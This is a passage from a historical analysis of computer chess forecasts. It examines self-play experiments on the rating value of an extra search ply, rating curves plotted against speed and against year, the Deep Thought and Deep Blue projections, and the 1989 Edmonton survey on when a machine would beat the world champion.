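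Long games make this worse, and these averaged between 80 and 110 moves in the plots of Junghanns and colleagues, while masters usually finish in about 40. The team also scored the games as they stood after 10 moves, 15 moves and so on up to 50, to see how the deeper copy's advantage built up. Fixed depth probably adds to the length, because a program playing on a clock searches deeper as pieces leave the board, while a program held to six plies searches no deeper in a simple endgame than in a crowded middlegame.

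If this account is right, the straight line in self-play would bend once programs searched deeply enough to make few serious mistakes. Heinz found the idea helpful but was not convinced that the evidence would stand up to proper statistical testing. It is still a reason for caution about extending the line, because the proposed mechanism for keeping it straight depends on weak play.

### Counting changed moves

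Newborn tried to estimate the value of an extra ply without playing thousands of games. In 1985 he had Belle search 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies and counted how often each additional ply changed the best move. He assumed that a move chosen by a deeper search is usually better than the one it replaces, so a ply that changes the choice more often should add more strength. His counts closely matched Thompson's self-play results, and searching each position once gave him data at depths where matches would have taken far too long.

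Hyatt and Newborn repeated the test in 1997 with Hyatt's program Crafty, searching 347 positions to 14 plies. From nine plies on, Crafty's best move changed in 15% to 17% of positions with each added ply. This rate hardly declined with depth, although they had expected it to. If Newborn's hypothesis is right, the value of an added ply should hardly decline either.

Heinz (1999) ran nearly the same positions through another program, DarkThought, and found that the best move changed in about 16% of searches between 11 and 14 plies. The rate at the fourteenth ply was 13.7%. With some 340 positions, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the lower figure could be either the start of a decline or chance.

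When an added ply changes a program's choice of move, the program may be returning to a move it preferred at a shallower depth. Programs of this kind tend to alternate between two moves with almost the same score, favouring one at odd depths and the other at even depths. Heinz's *Experimental Results* (1999) therefore counted separately the moves that had not come out best at any earlier depth. These made up 30% to 50% of the changes, so an added ply produced a new choice in only 5% to 8% of positions. Heinz also found that Hyatt and Newborn's published figures for Crafty did not match their own result file, so he used counts he had recomputed from the file.

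The rate did not stay steady in every phase of the game either. According to *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*, which covers 130 positions mostly from endgames, the rate for both programs dropped markedly from the ninth ply.

The method's main weakness is that it doesn't directly measure how much better the new move is, only how often the move changes. Replacing a blunder counts the same as swapping one rook move for an equally good one. Junghanns and colleagues tried to address this with a second count, limited to changes that shifted the program's evaluation by more than a set amount. This count still relies on the program's own evaluation function, and a flaw in that function will affect both the old choice and the new one. The Crafty result weakened the case that progress would end early, but nobody could convert 16% into rating points without going back to the self-play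 matches.

### A copy is not a human opponent

All these figures come from games between a program and a slightly shallower copy of itself, but the projections concerned a match against a person, who is a very different opponent. Playing more of these self-play games would not fix this further problem.

Two copies of a program evaluate positions in the same way, so they head for the same kinds of position and make the same errors of judgment. The deeper copy searches nearly everything its opponent does and one ply more, so it can exploit mistakes that the extra ply exposes. A strong human player makes different mistakes and can choose positions in which the extra ply finds nothing, as Levy did in Toronto. Self-play may therefore overstate how much an extra ply helps against people. In 1990, as Heinz noted, Berliner's group raised doubts about the size of self-play differences.

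Their own table allows a rough test, because Hitech played Lotech as well as itself. Against the seven-ply Lotech, Hitech scored 3½ out of 16 when searching four plies and 13 out of 16 when searching seven, a rise of 476 rating points, or 159 per ply. Over the same depths, the three matches between Hitechs one ply apart add up to 675 points, or 225 per ply. Against the eight-ply Lotech, each extra ply from depth five to eight was worth an average of 171 points, compared with 212 in self-play. Against the nine-ply Lotech, the figures from depth five to nine were 158 and 223. Only against the six-ply Lotech was the gain larger than in self-play, at 230 points per ply compared with 225.

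Each match had only 16 games, so none of these four comparisons is reliable alone, and they share some of their games. Together they suggest that an extra ply raised a program's rating by about a fifth to a third less against a different opponent than against a copy of itself. Lotech used the same search as Hitech and part of the same evaluation function, so the shortfall against people could well be larger.

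Tournament results were too crude to settle how much one more ply was worth. The figure for Chess 4.5, more than 60 points per doubling, was a minimum based on a loose comparison, and it is consistent with either 65 or 100 points.

If doubling a machine's speed adds 75 rating points against people instead of 100, a machine 650 points behind the champion needs almost nine doublings to catch up instead of six and a half. At two years per doubling, it would catch up more than four years later, in about 2000 instead of 1996, even if the gain per doubling doesn't shrink as the search gets deeper.

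## Historical rating curves across programs and years

Self-play matches did not show how much an extra ply was worth against people. Human tournaments provided some evidence, and by the mid-1980s programs had been playing in them for almost twenty years. Several forecasters plotted the ratings of different machines and extended the line to the champion's level. This avoided the problem of a program playing its own copy, but it lost the control that made self-play useful, because the machines differed in program, budget and team.

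Some forecasters plotted rating against the logarithm of computing power to predict how fast a machine must be to play at the world champion's level. Others plotted rating against the year to predict directly when a machine would reach that level.

### Rating against computing power

James Gillogly introduced what he called the technology curve in his 1978 dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the curve plots playing strength against the binary logarithm of positions searched per second. Each unit on the horizontal axis is one doubling of speed, so a straight line means a constant gain in strength per doubling.

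Gillogly's program, TECH, relied on brute force and had very little chess knowledge. In an online message, *Limitations of brute-force programs*, Gillogly (1981) recalled that TECH played at class D level, roughly 1200 to 1400 on the American scale, but that its rating still rose linearly with thinking time. Raising the time limit for 50 moves from 120 to 150 minutes added 80 points, and raising it to 180 added another 80. These increases of 25% and 20% imply about 250 to 300 points per doubling of time. TECH needed 25 times the speed to search two plies deeper, which implies a gain of roughly 600 to 700 points per ply, about three times Belle's gain per ply.

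Gillogly expected the gain per doubling to shrink a few rating classes higher up. He estimated that TECH could reach at most 13 plies, using about 400,000 processors, before the speed of light limited further growth. He gave no rating for such a machine, but that many processors amount to 18.6 doublings, which at 250 points each would have taken TECH to about 6000. That is more than twice the rating of any human, so the gain had to shrink at some point.

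Szabo (1984), in *Computer chess tactics and strategy*, used the curve of rating against speed to judge how much chess knowledge contributed to a program's strength. If a program's rating lies well above the curve for its speed, something other than speed must explain the difference. By this measure, Szabo named Nuchess the best program of the time.

Szabo and Szabo (1988) later fitted a technology curve to the combined results of their own TechMate games and Belle. They concluded that the advantage of better technology falls rapidly as machines get stronger. But TechMate had gained 156 points per doubling, while the much faster Belle had gained only 88 to 100. The pooled data would therefore show a steep fall even if neither program's own results did.

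Monty Newborn plotted the tournament ratings of many programs against the number of positions each examined in three minutes. He arrived at the rule of 100 points per doubling, which Condon and Thompson later compared with their Belle results.

The rule held up fairly well over the next decade. In 1979 the top programs examined up to two million positions per move, and the best rating was a little above 2000. Deep Thought examined about 135 million and had a rating of 2552 in 1990. The rating rose by about 550 points over six doublings, or 90 per doubling, although programmers also improved the software a great deal in those years.

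Comparing just two machines gives a far less stable answer. Deep Thought searched about six times as fast as Hitech, or 2.6 doublings in speed. The comparison gives 152 points per doubling with Hitech's 1985 rating of 2150, but only 53 with its 1990 rating of 2413. This gap comes entirely from improvements to Hitech other than speed.

Chess enthusiasts made similar calculations. In the Usenet thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), one poster estimated that a new Pentium processor would run a chess program four times as fast as the usual home computer. The poster reckoned that this would add less than one ply and so at most 200 points, raising a program rated 2400 to 2600, still well below Kasparov. Newborn's rule also gives 200 points for two doublings of speed.

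A projection of the speed needed to play at champion level might start from a 1979 program rated 2000 that examined two million positions per move. Kasparov's level was about 2850 on the American scale, so the program needed another 850 points. If each doubling of speed added 100 points, it would have to search about 4 million positions per second, compared with 18 million at 80 points per doubling and about 200 million at 60. A forecaster who wanted a date also had to guess when someone would build and pay for such a machine.

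### The figure of 50 to 70 points per ply

Some encyclopedia entries credit David Levy and Monty Newborn with an estimate of 50 to 70 rating points per ply, citing their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 195 to 232 points per ply found in self-play, or with Newborn's own rule, which comes to about 250.

The most likely explanation is that the figure of 50 to 70 points is the gain per doubling of speed. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an online post about modern programs, gives 70 points as the usual figure for doubling the thinking time. A gain of 50 to 70 points per doubling equals about 125 to 180 points per ply at the branching factors of the period. This is somewhat below the self-play results but close to the 158 to 171 points per ply that Hitech gained against three of the four Lotech versions in the comparison.

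If the figure applied to a ply, faster hardware would explain little of the programs' progress. The speed-up between 1979 and 1990 was worth about 2.4 plies, or 120 to 170 points, while the best rating rose by some 550. Better software would have had to supply the other 400 or so. This is possible, as Hitech's rise showed, but every self-play experiment found a ply to be worth more.

A forecast depends heavily on the choice of unit. If a ply added no more than 70 points, a program rated 2000 in 1979 would need at least 12 more plies to reach 2850. With speed doubling every two years, that would take until about 2039.

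### Rating against the calendar

In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986), a short article in the journal of the computer chess association, Levy based his line on the best performance ratings that programs had achieved from 1967 to 1985. Phelps and Whitley, citing the 1991 book, report that the extended line reached world champion level in 1994.

*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) puts MacHack, an early program from MIT, at around 1500 in the mid-1960s. If the line ran straight from about 1500 in 1967 to about 2850 in 1994, it rose about 50 points a year and passed through about 2300 in 1983. Belle, the leading program that year, had a rating of 2203. We would expect a gap of about 100 points if the line follows best performances, because a program usually performs above its rating in its best event.

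The inventor Ray Kurzweil arrived at a similar rate. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (Kurzweil, 1990) has a section on the world chess championship, and he is usually credited with forecasting that a computer would be champion by 1998, based on a gain of about 45 points a year. Some of his later summaries give a less precise date, so the annual gain is easier to check.

Kurzweil's date is cautious for that rate. At 45 points a year, a program that reached 2800 in 1998 would have been rated 2440 in 1990, close to Hitech's rating but more than 100 points below Deep Thought's. He may have started from a weaker machine, aimed at a higher target or left some margin. "By 1998" also allows for an earlier year.

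Other records can be used to test the 45 points. Moravec's book *ROBOT* (1998) charts computer chess ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. Prost describes ratings that climbed in a strikingly straight line to about 3200 in 2011. Both records include data from after 1990, which forecasters that year did not have.

| Record | Period | Change in rating | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
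| Best programs, as Levy cited them in 1984 | 1974–1983 | 1600 to 2203 | 67 |
| Belle to Deep Thought | 1983–1990 | 2203 to 2552 | 50 |
| Moravec | 1956–1997 | 800 to 2700 | 46 |
| Prost | Mid-1960s to 2011 | 1500 to 3200 | About 38 |

Kurzweil's 45 points a year is well within this range. The rise is fastest in the second-shortest record, which covers nine years. A forecaster who used only those years would have expected a computer champion much sooner than a forecaster who used all the years since 1967.

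Prost attributes the straight line to two kinds of exponential growth. Computing power grows exponentially, but so does the number of positions in a search as it gets deeper. Programs therefore gain depth at a steady rate, and if each ply adds 200 points, their ratings rise steadily too. At 200 points per ply, each doubling of computing power adds about 80 points, so a doubling every two years gives 40 points a year, close to the 38 in the table. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out improvements in software. Prost also warns that too many factors are involved to analyse the progress in detail.

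### What the lines mix together

A forecaster can extend a line fitted to ratings by year without knowing the branching factor, the value of a ply or whether deeper search brings diminishing returns. The forecaster only has to assume that whatever combination of hardware and ideas raised ratings in the past will keep raising them at the same rate. This made the method attractive when researchers could not agree on how much a ply was worth, but it also obscured why the trend might stop.

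Moravec attributes the rise mainly to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences searched, and also to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. Ten million is about 23 doublings, so if speed alone explained the 1,900-point rise on his chart, each doubling would have added about 82 points.

At the 79 to 109 points per doubling that most self-play experiments found, 23 doublings would add between 1,800 and 2,500 points, which is roughly the entire rise or more and leaves little for the other causes. The other improvements surely helped, so either a doubling added fewer points against people than in self-play, or programs started well below 800. The figure of 800 for 1956 can only be a rough guess, because no program played in a human tournament until the 1960s.

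Even careful testing does not always separate the effects of hardware from those of software. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other on standard machines, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found generally regular progress on the association's list from 1984 to 2018. In 2008, however, the best rating jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress. At that point the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a new version of the leading program, Rybka, appeared on the list. Both changes seem to have contributed to the jump.

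Funding is even harder to predict from a rating chart. Levy could not have known in 1986 that IBM would pay for a machine to beat Kasparov. Progress was also uneven. Regan notes that Moravec's chart has Deep Thought II, an improved version of Deep Thought, near 2700 in both 1991 and 1994, whereas a gain of 45 points a year would have added 135 points. Specialised machines tend to improve in jumps when a new design is ready, so a trend line can be right about the long-run average and still be off by two or three years at a given point.

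### Choosing the best result each year

Levy's use of the best performances introduces a bias, because a program's best result is partly luck. Forecasters also had few games against people to work with. *Brute Force in Chess and Science*, a conference paper for the 1989 computer world championship, pointed out that such an event shows only how well programs play against each other.

Regan's later ratings of Deep Thought, based on the quality of its moves, range across seven events in 1988 and 1989 from 2265 in the exhibition match against Kasparov to 2955 in a set of five games against masters and grandmasters. The median is 2780, so plotting only the best event would place the machine 175 points higher. The margins of error are at least 230 points either way, so most of this spread could be chance.

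Taking the best result from each year made the line steeper because programs entered many more events in the 1980s than in the 1960s. With a constant number of results per year, it would have raised the whole line equally. A six-game result has a standard error of about 100 points, so the best of ten will average about 150 points above the program's true strength. If the record went from one result a year in 1967 to ten in 1985, this alone would add about eight points a year to the slope.

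Extrapolating from a machine's best results would give too early a date. Its best result might reach the champion's rating in 1994 while its usual play was still 150 points lower, and at 45 points a year its usual play would need more than three years to catch up. In a 1990 paper that Regan quotes, Hans Berliner's group wrote more generally that projected gains had repeatedly exceeded the real ones.

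### How small errors move the date

The crossing date depends on three numbers:

crossing date = starting date + (target rating − current rating) / points gained per year

Deep Thought was rated 2552 in mid-1990, 248 points below the target of 2800. At 45 points a year, it would reach the target in five and a half years, at the start of 1996. The table shows how this date changes if the rate is lower or the target is wrong by 100 points.

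| Points gained per year | Target 2700 | Target 2800 | Target 2900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Late 1993 | Start of 1996 | Early 1998 |
| 35 | Late 1994 | Mid-1997 | Mid-2000 |
| 25 | Mid-1996 | Mid-2000 | Mid-2004 |

A 100-point error in the target rating shifts the predicted crossing date by a little over two years if ratings rise 45 points a year, and by four years if they rise 25. An equal error in Deep Thought's rating has the same effect. An error in the rate of progress matters more when progress is slow. Lowering the rate from 45 to 35 points a year delays the crossing by about a year and a half, but lowering it from 35 to 25 delays it by almost three more years.

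Nobody in 1990 could have ruled out a gain of either 35 or 55 points a year with much confidence. In an eighteen-year record like Levy's, a 100-point error at either end changes the slope of a line drawn between the two ends by five to six points a year. In the nine-year record from 1974 to 1983, the same error changes it by 11. Early ratings could easily be wrong by 100 points.

Kasparov's rating, the target in these extrapolations, was also uncertain. It was about 2850 on the American scale, on which Deep Thought earned its 2552. With this target, the projected date for computers to reach his rating moves to early 1997 if they gain 45 points a year and to the start of 1999 if they gain 35.

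Someone making a forecast in 1986 also had to decide which champion's rating to use as the target. The Spectator (1986) listed Bobby Fischer's highest rating as 2785, in 1972, and noted that Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov's predecessor, had twice reached 2725 before 1983. Choosing Fischer over Karpov raises the target by 60 points, which delays the forecast date by more than a year at 45 points a year.

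Kasparov's FIDE rating also rose, from about 2760 in late 1988 to its peak of 2851 in 1999, or nearly nine points a year. A machine that gained 45 points a year was therefore catching up with the champion at only about 36, which adds nearly a year and a half to the time needed to close a gap of 248 points. Levy's projected date of 1994 was just as sensitive to the champion's rating. If his line rose by about 50 points a year, an error of 100 points in that rating would have moved the date to 1992 or 1996.

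## Engineering projections from Deep Thought's speed

Forecasters who extended a line through past ratings had to assume that somebody would keep building faster machines, while engineers planning a particular machine could estimate its rating from its expected speed. Two detailed engineering estimates started from Deep Thought and projected ratings of 3400 and about 3000 for its successors. The faster of the two planned machines had the lower projected rating because the forecasters assumed very different gains per doubling of speed.

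### Deep Thought's record by 1990

Deep Thought beat Larsen, a former contender for the world title, at a tournament in Long Beach, California, in November 1988. It won five other games, drew one and lost one, and tied for first place with grandmaster Anthony Miles.

By the summer of 1990, according to Hsu and colleagues, Deep Thought had scored 50% in 10 tournament games against grandmasters and 86% in 14 games against International Masters. Its US rating of 2552 put it in the bottom half of the grandmaster range. In games since August 1988, when it reached 750,000 positions per second, its performance rating was above 2600.

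The higher figure is the better base for a projection from speed because it leaves out the games Deep Thought played when it was slower. It is still uncertain, since a rating based on ten games against equal opponents has a standard error of about 80 points. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, put the 25-game performance that won the Fredkin prize at more than 2650. A forecaster could reasonably have started anywhere between 2550 and 2650.

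Kasparov won both games of an exhibition match against Deep Thought in New York in October 1989. The machine used six processors instead of its usual two and searched more than two million positions per second. At 200 points per ply, the extra speed should have added about 110 points to its rating. Peterson wrote the following month, in the newspaper report *Beating the Computer at CHESS*, that the team had hoped for a draw at best. Kasparov avoided the daring attacks he was famous for and manoeuvred the machine into positions whose dangers lay beyond its search, much as Levy had done in Toronto.

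The team expected to lose but found the machine's play disappointing. Defects later turned up in the experimental software for the four- and six-processor versions, so Deep Thought went back to two processors for a game against Karpov in February 1990. It played well for 50 moves and then blundered in a drawn position. Hsu and colleagues believed that a stable six-processor version would have been fast enough to avoid the mistake. They may have been right, but they were planning a machine with a thousand processors and had not yet got six to work together reliably.

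### How the team arrived at 3400

Hsu had wanted from the beginning to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. By late 1989 IBM was planning a machine that would examine a billion positions per second. Murray Campbell, who had moved to IBM from Carnegie Mellon with Hsu, told Peterson that using technology to gain speed was "an easy way to make progress".

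In October 1990, Hsu and colleagues described in *Scientific American* a plan to combine a thousand chips that Hsu was designing, each of which would search at least three million positions per second. Together the chips would be at least 300 times as fast as one, rather than 1,000 times, because processors that share a search never work at full efficiency. The machine would therefore search at least 900 million positions per second, or about a billion.

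The projected rating follows from four numbers in the article: the two speeds, a branching factor of six and a gain of 200 points per ply. Researchers had settled on the 200-point figure in the 1970s.

speed-up = 1,000,000,000 / 750,000 ≈ 1,333 ≈ 6^4, or four plies

projected rating = 2600 + 4 × 200 = 3400

The four extra plies also match the depth the team expected. At three minutes a move and a branching factor of six, Deep Thought's speed allows a full-width search of between ten and eleven plies, and a billion positions per second allows 14 or 15. The article gives the same range, with forcing lines searched to between 30 and 60 plies.

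Hsu and colleagues wrote that the machine would play at 3400 "if the observed relation between processing speed and playing strength holds". They added that this rating was 500 points above Kasparov's record.

The French edition of the magazine printed a comment by Pierre Nolot, which the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot translated for a Usenet group in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)* (Alliot, 1990). Nolot pointed out that a machine rated 3400 would win 24 games out of 25 against a champion rated 2800, or win 23 and draw two. He asked why the team had written only that the machine would be strong enough to threaten the champion, when they should have said that it would destroy him.

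Nolot's arithmetic is right. A lead of 600 points gives an expected score of 97%, or just over 24 points from 25 games. Even the team's margin of 500 points gives 95%. Two days after Alliot's post, Hsu replied that the projection of a 3400 rating came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the English text made the team's reservations fairly obvious.

Their actual forecast was that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that a long list of other improvements would enable it to beat the champion, "perhaps as soon as 1992". A 1,333-fold speed-up is 10.4 doublings. To get from 2600 to Kasparov's 2900, the machine had to gain only 29 points per doubling, less than half the 77 assumed in the projection of 3400.

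The date depended on how quickly the team could build the machine. Hsu had designed Deep Thought's move-generator chip in about six months, but the new chip took more than three years. It had over a million transistors, compared with about 36,000 in the old one, and contained an evaluation function and a search controller as well as a move generator. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the first chips arrived in September 1995. The earliest date the team had suggested was 1992, but that year it had only Deep Thought 2, an interim machine that used the old move generator, so the projected rating was not tested.

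### Three assumptions about the gain per doubling

The other projection appears in *Parallel Computing Works*, an online book about research using computers with many processors. In *Speculation*, a short section near the end of the book's account of a parallel chess program, Robinson (1995) asks how strong a player engineers could build within five years of 1990 using the techniques of the time.

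The calculation starts with Deep Thought searching 500,000 positions per second. If chip speed doubled every year for five years, this would increase by a factor of about 30. Using about 1,000 processors would multiply it by another 250, a factor taken from the book's experiments. The result is 3.75 billion positions per second, almost four times the speed IBM planned.

Robinson then assumes that above 2500, each doubling of speed adds only 40 points. The total speed-up of 7,500 times is 12.9 doublings, which add 515 points and bring the machine to about 3015. The text rounds this to "somewhere near 3000".

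The book calls the figure of 40 a "naive extrapolation" of Ken Thompson's results with Belle. It equals roughly 100 points per ply, which is lower than any gain Thompson measured and about half of what Belle gained even in its deeper matches. Robinson's text assumes that the decline in Belle's gains between six and nine plies continued at greater depths, while the *Scientific American* projection assumes no decline.

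A third figure comes from IBM's hardware planning, for which the Deep Blue team estimated a gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes this estimate from *Deep Blue* (Tan, 1995), a three-page conference abstract by the project's manager, C. J. Tan. The 2022 paper's first author is the MIT researcher Neil Thompson, not the Thompson who designed Belle. A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, so the estimate equals about 60 points per doubling, or 156 per ply at a branching factor of six.

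Tan's abstract comes immediately before *Deep Blue System Overview* in the same conference proceedings. For a thousandfold speed-up, Tan's rule adds 600 points, while the two figures Hsu and colleagues gave in the overview imply 770 or 1,000. Perhaps Tan rounded a factor of six up to ten. Either way, in 1995 the project had no single agreed figure for the rating gain from extra speed, on which its forecast most depended.

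The table applies each assumption to both planned speeds, starting from a rating of 2600 at 750,000 positions per second.

| Assumed gain per doubling | Rating at 1 billion positions per second | Rating at 3.75 billion positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 77 points (200 per ply) | 3400 | 3550 |
| 60 points (200 per tenfold speed-up) | 3225 | 3340 |
| 40 points | 3015 | 3090 |

The two published projections differ by about 400 points, and the lower one is for the faster machine. The assumed gain per doubling of speed therefore accounts for more than the whole difference. Raising that gain from 40 to 77 points adds 385 to 460 points to the projected rating, while almost quadrupling the speed adds 75 to 150.

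Both projections put the machine above any human player, but Robinson is more cautious about what that would mean. Robinson warns that the machine's style would be extremely unbalanced and that the deep positional play of the best humans might defeat it, and also recalls the computer scientists who lost their bets to David Levy through overconfidence.

### Working back from Kasparov's level

In 1995 Hsu, Campbell and their new colleague Joseph Hoane calculated how fast a machine would have to be to play Kasparov on equal terms. They put the rating difference in the 1989 match at roughly 350 points and added the 200 points they thought Kasparov could gain by studying the machine's games. To make up 550 points at 200 per ply, Deep Thought would have to search 2.75 plies deeper, which they rounded up to three. Searching three plies deeper required a speed-up of 6^3, or 216 times. Deep Thought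 searched about 700,000 positions per second by their count, so the new machine would need to search at least 150 million.

Hsu and colleagues again made the result conditional on the gain per ply staying the same. To show how much this mattered, the next table gives the speed a machine would need under each assumption, without rounding the plies up.

| Assumed gain per doubling | Speed needed to make up 350 points | Speed needed to make up 550 points |
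|---|---|---|
| 77 points | 16 million positions per second | 97 million |
| 60 points | 39 million | 390 million |
| 40 points | 300 million | 9.6 billion |

A billion positions per second would have been enough in five of the six cases, falling short only if a doubling added 40 points and Kasparov had prepared thoroughly. By this reckoning, the machine needed at least 52 points per doubling against a prepared champion and 33 against an unprepared one. The plan therefore had a good margin for error in the gain per doubling, though a much smaller one than the figure of 3400 suggests.

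The team also thought it conceivable that a small version of the new machine, a single card with eight chips, could match an unprepared Kasparov if they optimized it properly. Each chip was about as fast as the whole of Deep Thought 2, which they considered only about 200 points weaker than Kasparov. Eight chips give at most three doublings in speed, so each doubling would have to add at least 67 points, unless the new chips' better evaluation function supplied some of the gain.

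In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Ken Thompson recalled estimating that a world-class program would need to search 12 or 13 plies, which also implies a required speed.

At a branching factor of six, a 12-ply search produces 2.2 billion final positions and a 13-ply search 13 billion. A machine with three minutes per move must therefore examine 12 million to 73 million positions per second. This range is less than a tenth of the speed IBM planned and overlaps with the speeds in the first row of the table, even though Thompson made his estimate before Deep Thought existed.

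His estimate assumes a program that searches as Belle did, putting most of its effort into full-width depth. Later machines devoted much of their search to selective extensions. Campbell and colleagues found that these extensions typically reduced Deep Blue's full-width search by two plies. In 1997 it averaged 126 million positions per second and reached a full-width depth of 12.2 plies in three minutes. A program with a branching factor of six and no such extensions would need only about 17 million positions per second to reach that depth in the same time. A forecast in plies can therefore differ from a forecast in positions per second for the same machine.

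### Did the gain continue above 2500?

The 3400 projection applied a gain measured on weaker machines to ratings that no machine had reached. Self-play experiments had stopped at nine plies, where Belle's rating would have been roughly 2400. Robinson's text described the relationship between speed and strength as well understood only for ratings below 2500.

In their 1995 paper, Hsu and colleagues gave a reason to expect the gain to continue. They wrote that Belle's improvement in self-play had tapered off seriously beyond eight plies, but that this did not happen when faster machines appeared. Deep Thought, and to a lesser degree Hitech, played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed. Hsu and colleagues suggested that Belle might not have been designed to benefit from greater speed, and that selective search, which had not worked well on slow computers, might have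 helped the later machines. Deeper searches might also need different chess knowledge.

These explanations undermine the comparison as a test of speed. If better selective search and different knowledge lifted Deep Thought above Belle's curve, its rating does not show how much Belle would have gained by searching as fast. Hitech is an even weaker example because its rating had risen 263 points with no change in speed.

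Even with all these improvements included, a rough calculation gives a gain of less than 200 points per ply. Belle was rated 2200 when it searched about eight plies. Deep Thought searched about two and a half plies deeper by the same measure and played at a level between 2550 and 2600. That is 140 to 160 points per ply, or 54 to 62 per doubling of speed, which agrees well with Tan's figure of 60. Ratings kept rising beyond the depth where Belle's gains had seemed to shrink, but more slowly than the 3400 projection required.

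Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, a set of conference slides from after the 1997 match, charts rating against search depth for Belle at four to eight plies and for Hitech, Deep Thought and Deep Thought 2. The chart also marks Kasparov's level and a "Deep Blue Target Zone". It makes the trend look like the effect of depth alone, although every machine after Belle also had a different program.

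Deep Thought 2 was the best available test of the projections above 2500, because the same team built it and Deep Thought around the same move-generator chip. A version with 14 processors searched three to five million positions per second, four to seven times as many as Deep Thought, or 2.0 to 2.8 doublings. The team estimated its strength by 1995 at close to 2600 on the international scale.

The gain from this extra speed depends on how one rates the older machine. By the team's account, Deep Thought was 350 points behind Kasparov in 1989 and Deep Thought 2 was 200 points behind in 1995. That is a gain of 150 points, or 54 to 75 per doubling of speed. But if Deep Thought's performance rating of 2600 on the American scale equals 2500 to 2530 on the international one, the gain was only 70 to 100 points, or 25 to 50 per doubling.

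Both calculations attribute all of the improvement to speed, although much else changed. Campbell and colleagues describe a completely rewritten search, an evaluation function with additional features, and a new method of choosing reasonable opening moves when the opening library had none. They also record that the machine began with 24 processors and lost some over the years as they failed. Yet the team reported that it rose from average grandmaster strength to close to 2600 between 1991 and 1995. Work on the software must have produced that rise, so speed accounts for less of the total improvement than the calculations assume.

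The evidence therefore suggests that above 2500, a doubling in speed added less than 77 points, and perhaps no more than Robinson's 40. The estimate is imprecise because the machine played few games against people under tournament conditions, and an error of 50 points in either machine's rating would change the estimate by about 18 to 25 points per doubling.

Results against other programs were no clearer. The ICGA's tournament records page, *Deep Thought (Chess)*, shows that Deep Thought won all five of its games at the 1989 computer world championship. In 1995, Deep Thought 2, playing as Deep Blue Prototype, scored 3½ out of 5 at Shatin, Hong Kong. It was several times faster than the original but did not finish as far ahead of its opponents, though they had also improved and five games prove very little.

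By then the team had stopped relying on speed alone. Hsu and colleagues concluded from Deep Thought 2 that the hardware had to include the long-range chess knowledge the machine lacked, and that a deeper search should also be more selective. For example, the hardware could not recognise endgames in which each side has one bishop and the bishops move on squares of opposite colours. Such endgames are often drawn even when one side has extra pawns. The programmers corrected for this in software, and they kept the correction even though it slowed the machine, because they thought the knowledge was worth more than the lost speed.

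## Expert forecasts from 1988 to the eve of the 1997 match

By 1989 most people working on computer chess knew the rating curves and the usual estimate of how many rating points an extra ply of search added. They still disagreed by decades about when a machine would beat the world champion, mainly because many doubted that the trend would continue at the highest ratings.

### The Edmonton survey

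At the world computer chess championship in Edmonton, Canada, in May 1989, David Levy asked 43 computer scientists and strong chess players in what year a program would "be able to defeat the human World Champion". He and Newborn printed the answers in their 1991 book, and Jay Whitley summarized them in his 1993 Usenet thread with Phelps. The mean among those who named a year was 2005. Whitley judged the median to be about 2000.

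The table lists the answers that Whitley attributed to named people. The last column shows how fast the best machine's rating would have to rise to reach Kasparov's by the predicted year, starting about 300 points behind on the American scale.

| Respondent | Answer | Points per year needed from 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1994 | 60 |
| Larry Kaufman | 1995 | 50 |
| Robert Hyatt | 2000 | 27 |
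| Median of the group | About 2000 | 27 |
| Mean of the group | 2005 | 19 |
| David Levy | 2014 | 12 |
| David Cahlander | Never | None |

Ratings had been rising by 45 to 50 points a year, so Hsu and Kaufman expected little more than a continuation of the trend. The median answer implies roughly half that rate. Some respondents probably expected progress to slow down, and others may have thought that a machine would need a rating well above the champion's to beat him. Hsu's team later thought Kasparov could gain 200 points by studying a machine's games. At 45 points a year, a machine 300 points behind in 1989 would be almost 200 points ahead by 2000, so anyone who accepted the trend and allowed for that gain would have answered 2000.

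Levy's answer, 2014, is harder to explain, because it was twenty years after the crossing date on his own graph. By then, a line rising 45 points a year would have put machines more than 800 points above Kasparov. He evidently did not trust the line he had drawn. He also wrote a chapter on how programs would beat Kasparov for *Computers, Chess, and Cognition* (1990), which grew out of the Edmonton event and has a preface by Thompson. The editors, Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer, described his proposal as knowledge engineering, or writing an expert's knowledge into the program. They thought the idea was powerful but quite difficult to carry out, which is consistent with his late date.

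Levy was probably not alone in giving a late date. The mean answer was 2005, so if the earlier half of the answers averaged 1996, for example, the later half must have averaged 2014. The mean also leaves out everyone who answered "never", so it understates the group's scepticism.

### From three years to twenty-five

Deep Thought's win over Larsen in November 1988 encouraged some very early forecasts. In February 1989, Rocks's *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, a New Zealand newspaper column, reported that Hans Berliner expected a successor to Deep Thought to be stronger than Kasparov within three years. The column mistook Berliner, who led the rival Hitech group, for the head of the Deep Thought project. A year later, Leinecker's magazine item *Deep Thought* (1990) quoted a forecast of four years from Jim Adams of the ACM.

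Kasparov's two easy wins in October 1989 came between these forecasts. The Los Angeles Times (1989) estimated that all but the world's top 100 or so players would now lose to the best machines, but said the match vividly demonstrated how far the researchers still had to go. The result did not discourage Hsu. He had forecast 1994 in Edmonton, and a year after the match he and his colleagues gave 1992 as the earliest date.

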